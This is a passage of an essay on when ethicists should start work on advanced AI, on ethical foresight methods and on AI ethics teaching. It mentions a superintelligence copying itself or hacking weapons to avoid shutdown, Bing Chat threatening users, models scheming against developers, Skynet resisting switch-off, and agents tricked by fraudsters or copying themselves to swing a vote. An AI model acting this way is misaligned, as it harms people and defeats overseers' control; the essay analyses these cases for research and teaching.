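Without extra leverage, starting now is better only if *q* is above 0.7. In the earlier forecasts, the chance that the systems arrive by the late 2030s is about 20 percent (the expert panel) or 50 percent (Ord). If an ethicist could instead do the work in the late 2030s, she should wait unless starting now gives her work roughly two to three times the leverage. On these forecasts, fear that the systems will come soon is not enough to justify early work that is likely to become irrelevant.

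The model understates the case for early work in two ways. It treats *p* and *q* as independent, but systems that arrive soon will probably resemble today's, so early work is most likely to be relevant when late work would come too late to help. It also assumes the ethicist chooses only once, whereas in practice she can start now and revise.

### Will there be later chances to intervene?

Some people doubt that the work is urgent because they think humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, which would leave plenty of time to reconsider. In 2016 Eric Schmidt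 of Google's parent company asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are unreliable, because a superintelligent machine could hack into a weapons system it wasn't allowed to use, or copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Anyone who makes the checkpoints argument already accepts that the machine is superintelligent, so they can't object that Swoboda and colleagues are simply assuming extraordinary abilities.

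They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but using it requires people to recognise the danger and agree to stop. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The heads of three companies have since called for a slowdown, so an agreement looks less far-fetched than it did. But the companies have different interests and would still have to settle the terms.

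Governments may also lose the ability to restrain AI before anyone notices. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how this could happen, for example because powerful chips have spread too widely or someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model. He argues that we may be unable to tell when we are about to pass the point of no return, and recommends measures that require little sacrifice now and keep restraint possible.

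Ord is more hopeful. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he expects gradual progress to make the danger visible, because leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do. But he thinks a sudden jump could deprive society of warning shots, the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation.

Even a checkpoint that everyone notices requires earlier ethical work. A government that finds a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon has to decide how much risk it may accept and whose consent it needs. It will decide better if somebody has worked on those questions before companies have billions of dollars at stake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. This would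 help people recognize the checkpoint, since they get used to a series of small advances, but they would still have to decide what the trigger obliges them to do.

### Leaving questions to AI-assisted researchers

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that paper, also consider a stronger reason to wait, which is that AI may soon do some of the work far better. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand makes a difference only until that happens. The same may be true of philosophy if Lazar is right about how well models analyse moral problems, and an ethicist might soon write in an afternoon a paper that now takes her two years.

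In the simple model, if AI makes late work ten times as valuable, late work is worth 2 and early work 0.3, even with a 0.8 chance that the systems arrive before the late work is done. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses in AI development, similarly finds that earlier months of a pause are worth more than later ones unless stronger models make later safety research much more productive.

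MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems for later, including most of those raised by nanotechnology. But they give several examples of problems that cannot wait. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence developed later. In other cases, early decisions set lasting precedents. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not help people reach agreement any faster.

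Their most interesting reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. They could agree now that whichever country develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to make that offer. They would also need a way to enforce the agreement against the winner, which is already hard and gets harder with delay.

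People also cannot leave it to future AI to decide what that AI should value. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses? Its makers have to choose an answer, or a way for the system to reach one, before anyone can ask for its advice. People will also need enough understanding of their own to judge its advice on how much power to give AI, because no program can check that advice.

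### Waiting for evidence

Politicians often want evidence of harm before they act, as California's governor did when he vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the right response to missing evidence depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers do it, and many produce information, as nutrition labels do. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, since many of them would help supply the missing evidence.

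Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn much from it, however long they waited. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures to make such evidence available, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

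Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with similar calls that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is already strong. Some of the researchers they criticise demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which is close to Casper and colleagues' own view of substantive rules. The remaining dispute is largely about how burdensome process rules would be. Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light, partly because leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things these rules would require. It could be heavier for a small company that has made no such promise.

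Ethical research needs less evidence than either kind of rule, because an argument about what companies owe the public does not force them to do anything. Early research can therefore often meet Nordmann's demand that the evidence be strong enough for the proposed response.

### Planning for many dates

Ethicists also can't wait until they know when highly capable systems will arrive, because they will probably find out only when the systems are almost here. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80 percent chance that transformative AI is between 3 and 100 years away. He compares officials who pick a convenient date from this range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

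He recommends giving early dates for transformative AI somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for them. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. A slow project that is several times as useful as the quickest alternative would still be worth more after that reduction.

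It is hard to know in advance which slow projects will be several times as useful. Ord's examples include his own book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that more than 10,000 people have joined. Both succeeded, and a fair estimate would also have to count projects that failed, such as books that nobody read. His discount is easier to apply. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years should halve the value of a five-year project, and many such projects would still be worth doing.

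Ord's advice also affects what the work should be about. By 2035 the leading companies, the government and the technology may all have changed, so a project meant to last that long should depend less on present details. Since people disagree so much about when highly capable systems will arrive, they can divide the work so that no one has to prepare for every possible date. One ethicist can advise a company on the agent it will release next spring while another trains doctoral students.

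### What must start now and what can wait

These arguments suggest different starting dates for different ethical tasks:

| Task | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may expose the public to a risk of extinction | Now | Companies are already making the decision |
| Setting conditions for stopping development | Now | Agreement gets harder once people know who would lose by it |
| Limiting how much power AI can give one group | Now | A group that has gained such power can block the limits |
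| Deciding what an AI should do when its instructions conflict | Now, with frequent revision | Its later advice will depend on the answer |
| Training people to work on these questions | Now | It takes years, and the skills apply to many systems |
| Writing detailed rules for a particular kind of agent | When developers have a design | Earlier rules would probably not fit |
| Deciding how to divide resources beyond the solar system | Later, if countries first agree not to claim them | AI may help, and an agreement would keep the question open |
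| Describing how a humanity transformed by superintelligence should live | Later | Nobody knows enough about those people or their circumstances |

Some work on the treatment of digital minds is better done early, and some late. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) argues that governments should prepare for possible AI sentience before anyone has proved it, while designs and institutions are still flexible. That is a good reason to start research and decide who will judge the evidence, but specific rights may have to wait until the relevant designs are known. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, for example, that anyone with a saved copy of a digital person could restart her after she had chosen to leave. She might therefore need a right to leave permanently. An ethicist can explain now why that right could matter, but its wording will depend on how such copies work and what makes two of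 them the same person.

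## Methods of ethical foresight

Since the mid-2000s, ethicists have developed several methods for finding a system's moral problems before anyone builds it. To see how the methods differ, suppose a company plans to sell an agent that manages a person's purchases and correspondence. A customer, Nadia, will give it access to her mailbox and bank card, along with a monthly budget. For weeks at a time, it will answer her routine letters and buy what she needs without asking her.

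*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people have always delegated work when they lacked the skill to do it or when somebody else could do it more efficiently. Unlike a human secretary, however, an AI agent could work for ten million people at once, and it may also work for a company that sells things to them.

### Brey's three levels

The philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, begins with what ethicists can know without a detailed forecast. When engineers were developing nuclear power, people already knew that any version of it would produce radioactive waste. Brey calls this the generic approach. It is fairly reliable, but it misses problems that arise only in particular products or uses. His own method, anticipatory technology ethics, therefore adds forecasts and looks for problems at three levels:

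| Level | What it covers | A question about Nadia's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A collection of related techniques | A language model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Should anyone connect one to a bank account? |
| Artifact | A product or procedure that uses them | The agent stores letters from people who never agreed to let it read them. May it keep them? |
| Application | A particular way of using or configuring the product | Nadia sets up a second agent for her grandmother, who has dementia. Whose wishes should it follow? |

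For the first level, Brey would ask engineers, who know best what the techniques can do. For products and uses, he recommends existing forecasts and panels that also include historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Ethicists may even take ideas from science fiction, as long as they check whether the ideas are plausible.

Ethicists then compare each description with a list of values. Brey's checklist covers harms, rights, justice and well-being. A word like "privacy" is too vague to test a product against, so he first turns it into a condition that can be checked. If privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, the ethicist asks who will have that control. Nadia will have it because she can refuse to connect her mailbox, but her sister, who writes to her about a divorce, will not. The product therefore most seriously threatens the privacy of people who never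 bought it.

Next, the ethicist evaluates how serious and likely each problem is, and which values conflict. A notice at the foot of Nadia's letters would warn her sister, but it would also tell everybody that Nadia no longer answers her own mail, which she may want to hide if she is ill. The results can lead to a design change, a division of responsibilities or advice to governments. For instance, the company could let senders mark letters that only Nadia may open.

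Any checklist will miss something. Brey's example is the proposal that advanced robots should have rights, which few lists of human values would suggest. He therefore also recommends searching the literature and asking the people affected. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, cite Shilton's 2015 finding that design teams usually can't evaluate a prototype until it is finished, and by then they have settled some of the choices that ethicists hoped to influence.

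*What is anticipatory ethics about?*, an essay on the website of the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, raises a more basic objection. Neither Brey nor the reviews that followed measured how well any forecasting method performs, and the essay expresses doubt that such methods do better than random guessing. That is too harsh on short-term forecasts of what AI can do, but the record of forecasts about social effects gives it some support. The objection also matters less for those of Brey's results that don't depend on how widely a system is used. For example, anyone who knows what the agent is supposed to do can see the threat to Nadia's sister, whether or not millions of people buy it.

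### Scenarios in which morals change

Nadia's sister might stop objecting once everyone has an agent. Brey's checklist consists of values that people hold now, and technology can change those values. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, therefore write scenarios in which technology and morality affect each other. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, complains that ordinary scenarios often treat moral beliefs as fixed and leave out disputes. The alternative has three steps:

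1. Describe present morals. Most people accept a business letter that a secretary wrote, but they expect a friend's letter to come from the friend.
2. Work out the coming controversy, using arguments that recur in disputes about new technology. The company promises Nadia more time for her friends. A critic replies that an agent that writes condolences deceives the bereaved. The company offers to label such letters, and the critic answers that users will switch the label off because nobody wants labelled condolences.
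3. Judge which resolution is most plausible. Perhaps by 2035 people accept agents' letters about arrangements but expect a phone call after a death. Someone without an agent now seems rude, because she takes two days to reply.

The scenario ends with a new social obligation to own an agent. An ethicist who applied only today's values might have warned about deception but missed the pressure on people who don't want an agent.

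Brey objects that this method predicts what people will argue about and accept, not what they ought to accept. If the agent quietly favours shops that pay its maker, customers may never notice, and the scenario will then contain no controversy about it. People may also get used to something that wrongs them. Whoever writes the scenario still has to judge whether the outcome is good.

Boenink and her colleagues wrote a scenario about medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Most of that period is over, so researchers could now compare the scenario with what happened. Floridi and Strait describe the scenario in their review but don't make this comparison. They argue that small, local changes in morals are easier to forecast than changes in institutions or abstract principles, because fewer unknowns affect them. This is plausible, but they give no scores to support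 it. A related Dutch project, *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, planned to match its speculation about each field with a historical case. Such a precedent can show that a kind of dispute happens, but not that it will happen again.

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) applies ethical foresight to networks of AI agents that might order tests or adjust doses by themselves. It examines how these networks could change medical decisions, relationships and perceptions. If agents diagnose better than doctors, a doctor who doesn't use them may come to seem negligent. Patients may expect doctors to vouch for results that the doctors cannot explain, and to match a machine's patience and availability. If patients find an agent's simulated empathy satisfying, they may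 come to regard empathy as a technical skill.

Ranisch and Salloch note that most research on how technology changes morals studies past cases such as the contraceptive pill, and they call their own work informed speculation. They also begin to supply the judgement that Brey finds missing, arguing that if medicine exists to promote health, people may welcome a change in the doctor-patient relationship that serves health equally well. But almost all their claims are about what "may" or "could" happen, and some describe opposite outcomes. Agents might make patients more equal partners, or might shift authority from doctors to machines. Later events cannot show such claims to be wrong unless someone specifies which change to expect and by when.

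*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the same idea to rescue teams that work with robot swarms. The swarms may change what rescuers feel they ought to do as well as what they can do. For example, once a swarm can search a collapsed building, a commander who sends people in may look reckless.

### Floridi and Strait's review

Floridi and Strait compare six families of methods. Two are Brey's and the scenarios of moral change. The others are:

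| Method | What it needs | What it yields | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi surveys and prediction markets | Many people who understand the technology | A consensus or a single probability | Participants may share a misunderstanding |
| Technology assessment | Developers, citizens and officials willing to take part, often repeatedly | Advice that reflects many interests | It is slow, and companies find it hard to keep their plans secret |
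| Ethical technology assessment | Continuing talks with developers, guided by nine topics such as privacy | Warnings in time for the next version | Developers may overlook what outsiders would notice |
| ETICA, used in European policy | Published texts about emerging technologies | A ranking of problems and advice for governments | It can repeat errors in the texts, and its advice tends to be general |

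In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously, a facilitator summarises the answers, and the experts respond again until they largely agree. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome. Google and Microsoft have used such markets to predict when products would launch, but Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to forecast a technology's ethical outcomes. One reason may be that a bet can't be settled without a clear result. People could bet on whether a court will order the maker of Nadia's agent to refund a purchase by 2030, but not on whether the agent will wrong her.

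Floridi and Strait, whose research Facebook partly funded, pay particular attention to whether companies can use these methods. A company knows more than anyone about its unreleased product, but consulting outsiders takes time and may expose its secrets. Most of the methods also don't specify who inside the company should do the work, and they don't account for who makes the product. A dating app, for example, raises extra problems if it is made by Facebook, which already holds data about its users' friends.

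They recommend using several moral theories, because no foresight method can determine which theory is right. They also recommend repeating the analysis as the product changes, and they suggest tests with simulated users. Before Nadia's agent goes on sale, the company could have other AI agents send it a thousand forged invoices and count how many it pays. The company could then compare that count with the next version's. But the test would detect only the kinds of fraud that somebody had thought to simulate.

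### Experiments and outsiders

*The Science Fiction Science Method* recommends controlled experiments in which participants use an imitation of a technology that does not exist yet. Researchers have studied robot bosses, for instance, by secretly making the robot's decisions themselves. To study Nadia's agent, they could have human assistants answer volunteers' letters for a week and tell only half of the correspondents that an assistant wrote the replies. They could then measure whether those who knew trusted the letters less.

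Such an experiment can mislead because the volunteers may not behave like future customers, the real product may turn out different, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the technology then developed in another direction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* therefore advises studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that appear quickly. These criteria include Nadia's agent but exclude most questions about superintelligence.

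The method has one encouraging precedent. About a decade ago, experimenters found that people cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This subject has since become important, as companies have put autonomous agents into widespread use. The precedent doesn't establish whether people treat real agents as they treated the imitation agents in the experiments.

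Other recent projects aim to include more people or more evidence. *Anticipating impacts* (2025) used large-scale scenario writing to study generative AI in the news, because earlier research had mostly relied on technology developers' views. TechEthos, a European project on technologies such as brain implants and climate engineering, had experts and then citizens add to its scenarios, partly through a game. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several software tools for designers, including Farsight, which finds reports of past AI incidents relevant to a planned product. A designer of Nadia's agent might learn about an unfamiliar fraud this way, but searching past incidents helps least with harms that have no precedent.

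### Lazar's method: stay within the horizon

Lazar's method requires less prediction than most of these. He starts with what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's technology and institutions. An ethicist who imagines both a new machine and a new society has too few facts to constrain her. She also has little influence over a hypothetical machine, but she can help redesign a system similar to one she can already test.

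Within the horizon, Lazar asks which hazards and opportunities would arise if today's systems gained a plausible new ability and institutions stayed roughly as they are. Agents may remain too unreliable for years, match a competent computer user, or surpass everyone. The ethicist can examine each possibility separately, looking for features that make an outcome more likely and listing each hazard and opportunity.

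Suppose Nadia's agent becomes reliable enough to work alone for a month:

| What the agent does | Relevant fact about institutions today | Hazard | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between sellers | Sellers pay for prominent places in search results | Its maker takes commissions and steers Nadia's purchases | It compares every price and reads the terms that nobody reads |
| Reads all her mail | Some companies run both mailboxes and advertising | Its maker builds profiles of Nadia and everyone who writes to her | It recognises a forged invoice |
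| Writes in her name | People trust messages from someone they know | A fraudster who tricks the agent can use it to ask her friends for money | People who struggle with writing can deal with a landlord or a tax office |
| Complains at almost no cost | Many customers don't bother to complain | Companies make complaining harder, which hurts people without agents | Customers get the refunds that companies owe them |

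Lazar would use each row to find something people could change, rather than combine the rows into a verdict on whether such agents will be good for society. The first hazard, for example, depends on commissions as much as on the agent, so a law could reduce it by requiring the maker to act only in the customer's interest. In 2025, Lazar and two colleagues used similar reasoning to argue against agents that platform companies control.

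The table also shows where the method is weak. It gives each hazard one row, although a fraudster might take a friend's savings while a hidden commission costs Nadia a few dollars. Anyone deciding whether to allow the product still needs to estimate how large and how likely each effect is. The method also assumes that institutions will stay as they are, which is doubtful in the last row because companies will change their complaints procedures once millions of agents use them.

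Lazar cites no systematic test of the method's past results. Researchers could test the first row by giving the same shopping list to agents whose makers take commissions and agents whose makers do not, then comparing the bills. Testing a whole list of hazards would take longer. An ethicist could date the list, return to it after five years, and count the hazards that never appeared and the harms she had left out. She would also need to know whether anyone had acted on her warnings, as with the early warnings about discrimination.

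An informal check of much older predictions supports Lazar's caution. According to *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), the historian Jill Lepore revisited a 1968 book about the technology of 2018. Most of the machines its contributors expected appeared, but most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly expected people to send pictures and texts and operate computers from a distance, almost as universally as they used the telephone, but he added that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Lazar's method lets ethicists do somewhat better than Pierce without claiming to know the whole outcome, but Lepore's finding is a reason to expect gaps in their lists.

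### Three approaches to transformative AI

The method is harder to apply to transformative AI, because the AI's abilities are difficult to describe and most other things would change too. Lazar suggests three approaches, beginning with the most cautious.

An ethicist can criticise a developer's stated vision. Lazar's example is a company that promises a safe superintelligence but has not considered how the public could keep control of it. Suppose the maker of Nadia's agent announces that a later version will know what she wants better than she does, and will run her life on that basis. If the agent ends one of her friendships and she protests, her protest might show that it misjudged her, but the company has already said that it understands her wishes better than she does. Unless the company gives her a way to overrule the agent, she cannot correct its mistakes.

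Critics can criticize a company's plans using only what it has published, and this helps people decide now whether to support those plans. The criticism doesn't apply to companies with different plans, and when a company states its plans in a vague slogan, critics can easily attack something it never meant. The criticism's accuracy doesn't depend on a forecast, so the best way to check it is to see whether the company has an answer.

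The second approach is to find out where existing theories would fail. Lazar compares the result to a specification sheet listing what a better theory would have to do. "One person, one vote" is a good test case. Suppose some AI agents can legally vote. A town with 10,000 voters, one of them an agent, is about to reject the sale of a park by 5,400 votes to 4,600. The night before the vote, the agent, which supports the sale, makes a thousand copies of itself, and the sale passes by 5,600 to 5,400.

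Identical twins come from one embryo and each has a vote, so the copies can't be discounted just because they all came from one voter. Parents also add voters to a town by having children, but the agent's copies were ready overnight and agreed with it about everything, while children take 18 years to reach voting age, cost their parents a great deal and may vote against them.

The town could try several rules:

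- **One vote for each copy.** This treats every copy as a person, but whoever can afford enough computers can win any election.
- **One vote for the agent and all its copies.** This protects the other voters. But after ten years, one copy may be a nurse and another a miner, with opposite views about pay, and each would have a thousandth of a vote.
- **A vote only after a waiting period.** This prevents copying on the eve of an election, but an agent that can wait 18 years could still prepare for a later one.
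- **A vote only for copies that have come to differ.** This fits the nurse and the miner, but officials would have to examine voters' opinions, which threatens the secret ballot.
- **A limit on copying.** This keeps the numbers stable, but we would consider it a serious wrong if a government imposed such a limit on human families.

None of these rules covers a further trick, in which the copies vote separately and then merge into one agent before the count.

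The case also separates two reasons for giving everyone a vote. One is that voting pools many people's judgements. If 1,001 voters judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. If the voters are identical copies that all reason in the same way, the majority has only a 60 percent chance, so the extra votes don't improve the group's judgement. The other reason is that every person deserves an equal say in decisions that affect them. If each copy is a person with a life of its own, this is a reason to give it a vote even when its vote doesn't improve the group's judgement. We seldom have to choose between these reasons with human voters, but anyone developing a new theory of voting would have to decide which matters more, when copies become separate people, and who may create voters.

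This approach requires a precise theory and a coherent case in which the theory's assumptions fail, but not a prediction of when that case will occur. The risk is that a philosopher solves a puzzle that never arises, because no AI agent ever qualifies for a vote. A milder version of the puzzle could arise much sooner, though. Town councils often treat a large number of letters as a sign of strong feeling because writing one takes effort, and Nadia's agent could mislead them by sending a thousand under different names.

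Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, examines theories in a similar way without naming Lazar's method. Lu asks what would happen to theories about the nature of morality if AI systems could derive their own moral principles, intend to follow them and revise them. Many familiar versions of these theories might need substantial revision. For example, a relativist who thinks that right and wrong depend on a person's culture would have to decide which culture, if any, an AI belongs to. Lu is less convincing about present systems. Lu defines moral reasoning by what a system can do rather than how it works, but dismisses current language models partly because they predict the next word.

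Lazar's most ambitious approach is to build a new moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. He thinks it is better to explain how such a world could develop from ours than simply to imagine it ten years later. For the future of voting, an ethicist might propose this sequence:

1. Agents flood councils with letters.
2. Councils stop treating letters as evidence of public opinion.
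3. They accept comments only from people who prove their identity.
4. Companies that check identities gain power over who gets heard.
5. Voters demand a public service to replace them.

Readers can question each step separately, which they could not do with a finished picture of society in 2040. But even if the first step and each one after it has an 80 percent chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the chance of all five is only about 33 percent, so a theory designed for the last step could easily turn out to be useless. A council can already find out whether the first step has begun by counting its letters, although nobody can check the whole sequence in advance.

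## What AI ethics courses teach and could teach

Few students practise methods like these, because AI ethics courses deal mostly with systems already in use. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) sorted the topics in 24 American syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Only 9 of the 285 topics, or about 3 percent, concerned AGI, the singularity or similar subjects.

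### What the syllabi contain

Tuovinen and Rohunen (2021), in *Teaching AI Ethics to Engineering Students*, devised the categories that Hooper used, drawing on a pilot course they taught at the University of Oulu in Finland. They place each topic on two scales, one running from philosophy to technology and the other from practice to theory. This gives four categories:

| Category | Place on the scales | What it covers | Topics in Hooper's syllabi |
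|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless Foundations | Theory, philosophy | Established ethical ideas, such as utilitarianism | 56 (20%) |
| Practical Guidance | Practice, philosophy | Principles and guidelines for people who work with AI | 93 (33%) |
| Here and Now | Practice, technology | Present and near-future uses of AI and their problems | 127 (45%) |
| Beyond the Horizon | Theory, technology | AI's future potential and hypothetical scenarios | 9 (3%) |

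Hooper counted a topic only once per syllabus, so at most nine of the 24 courses listed a future topic. The count is a poor guide to class time, because "superintelligence" counts as one topic whether it gets ten minutes or three weeks. "Here and Now" also includes the near future, so a class on agents that run a recruitment department for months might fall there. The sample is also small. Hooper found the syllabi through Google, and 22 of the 24 came from universities in the top American category for research.

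Environmental problems, such as the electricity that data centres use, also accounted for only 9 of the 285 topics. Superintelligence took up so little of the syllabi that it can hardly have caused this gap, though some critics think it crowds out present harms.

Tuovinen and Rohunen gave superintelligence and other futuristic topics the least room in their course. They argue that the further ahead a lecturer looks, the less she knows about what AI will be able to do, and the less likely concrete guidelines are to remain useful. They still want students to learn something about visions of AI's future, along with ethical theory, which changes slowly. Their argument is a good reason not to teach rules for handling a superintelligence, but students can learn to reason about one without such rules.

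Many computing students are taught no AI ethics. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) examined 3,395 computing syllabi from leading Indian engineering institutions and found the subject in 75 of them, or 2.2 percent. The share would be higher among AI courses alone. Of the 75 syllabi, 60 percent covered AI ethics in a single session and 7 percent were devoted to it entirely. Privacy, law and data governance came up most often, in 42 percent. Safety came up in 16 percent, mainly in the sense of reliability and resistance to attack. None of the 75 described an assessment specifically on AI ethics.

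The emphasis on present systems predates ChatGPT. *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) examined 166 courses at 105 universities, using syllabi collected by January 2021. Software grouped words that often occur together, and the researchers labelled the five groups that concerned course content as media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. None of the five is specifically about future systems, although "future" and "robot" are among the ten most prominent words in the philosophy group. *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) used similar methods on 45 syllabi and found that the main shared topics were data, bias, privacy and fairness.

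Javed and colleagues also found that computer scientists mostly teach students to build systems responsibly, while humanities and law departments teach them to understand the social effects and the rules. This division would weaken a course on unsupervised agents, which would need to draw largely on engineering to address whether anyone can stop such an agent, and on other fields to address who should have the authority to do so.

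### Courses that look further ahead

Some courses cover both future AI systems and present ones. *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence*, an AI safety course at the University of Hong Kong, has 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials. Students read philosophers' arguments about catastrophic risk and reports of experiments in which current models schemed against their developers. They also read *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts used to predict who would commit another crime, and a report by the AI Now Institute on the power of technology companies. Students can therefore compare a harm that journalists have documented with one that philosophers only infer.

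The course's stated aims are less balanced than its reading list. The four listed outcomes include communicating about catastrophic risks, understanding alignment and explaining proposals for governing AI, but not judging how likely a catastrophe is. The lecturer may well cover this in class. If not, students could finish the course able to explain the danger without knowing how strong the evidence for it is.

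Angelou (2025) taught a philosophy course on AI risk at Queens College in New York that did cover likelihood. According to the course description, students would examine both the possibility and the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. The course also covered large language models, AGI and superintelligence, and had no prerequisites. Students worked online in their own time, which is convenient but makes it harder for them to debate one another. Tuovinen and Rohunen struggled to get students to debate even in live video classes.

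Technical courses can also cover future systems. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell that opened with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips and gradually sacrifices everything else to making more. Students then wrote two or three pages about the experience. One question was whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its goal can be called evil, or whether its designers are responsible. The game works much like Wiener's bottle factory, except that the student makes the ruinous decisions.

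Other lecturers use films. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) offers lecturers a case study on Skynet, the military computer system in *Terminator 2*. Skynet takes over strategic defence, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Students discuss whether it was rational to deploy a system with a perfect operational record, why anyone let it keep learning, and what constraints might have ruled out nuclear war as a solution. Burton and colleagues conclude that the problem was Skynet's extreme power, not extreme intelligence. They compare Skynet with real trading programs that contributed to sudden stock market crashes in 2010 and 2015.

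Their next case is about biased software in policing, lending and parole decisions. It opens with a quotation from the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls worry about superintelligence a distraction from these problems. A lecturer who teaches the two cases together therefore introduces students to the dispute about whether the first case deserves their time.

### Long careers and few hours

The best reason to include future systems is that students will work with AI for decades, and even the expert panel's cautious forecasts make AGI more likely than not within their careers. Courses can also fall behind much smaller changes. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes teaching final-year and graduate students in spring 2026 who had learned to build web applications with AI, but whose earlier courses had not covered AI agents,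 which companies were already selling. Students who had practised asking what a system may do without permission could have asked the same question about agents.

The best reason to leave highly capable future systems out of AI ethics courses is limited class time. Pisan planned to have students build a language model from scratch, but time ran short and he used the class time for their team projects instead. In Oulu, about half of the 30 students who signed up completed all the assignments, and several of those who gave feedback complained about the workload. An hour on future systems could instead go to auditing a hiring program, which some students may have to do in their first job.

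Another disadvantage of fiction is that the scriptwriter has already decided what the machine will do. A class can spend an hour on the ethics of Skynet's attack without asking what evidence would show that a real system might behave this way. Such a class is close to the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann described. Burton and colleagues argue that fiction can often teach more effectively than real events because it interests students and frees them from current political and economic considerations, but they don't cite any test of this. Real cases can also hold students' attention. Tuovinen and Rohunen opened their course with the case of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, and found that students were particularly interested in systems that threaten health, safety or liberty.

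A lecturer can teach the best questions from the Skynet case without using Skynet. For example, she can first ask whether a good record justifies letting an agent that sorts job applications act without human approval. The same question applies to any agent, so her students practise on a real system and still learn something they can use on a more capable one. The game and the film may be better as homework than as a substitute for a class.

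### A course, a unit or a short exercise

A separate course gives students time to read opposing arguments and change their minds. But a department has to find someone to teach it, and when the course is optional, as in Oulu, it mainly reaches students who are already interested.

Short exercises in technical courses can reach every student. *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education* (Grosz, 2026) lists sample questions for such exercises. In a course on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, students might ask how the choice of reward for a ride-hailing app could disadvantage certain groups. Grosz's examples all concern present uses, but a lecturer could easily extend this one by asking what would change if the app set its own fares for a year with nobody checking. But one question leaves little time for evidence about the future, and the lecturer may know little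 ethics. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) reports that many instructors feel unprepared to teach ethics.

A unit of a few sessions in an existing ethics course is a compromise. The lecturer can use ethical theory and real cases that students already know. But the unit reaches fewer people than exercises across a whole degree, and each session replaces other material.

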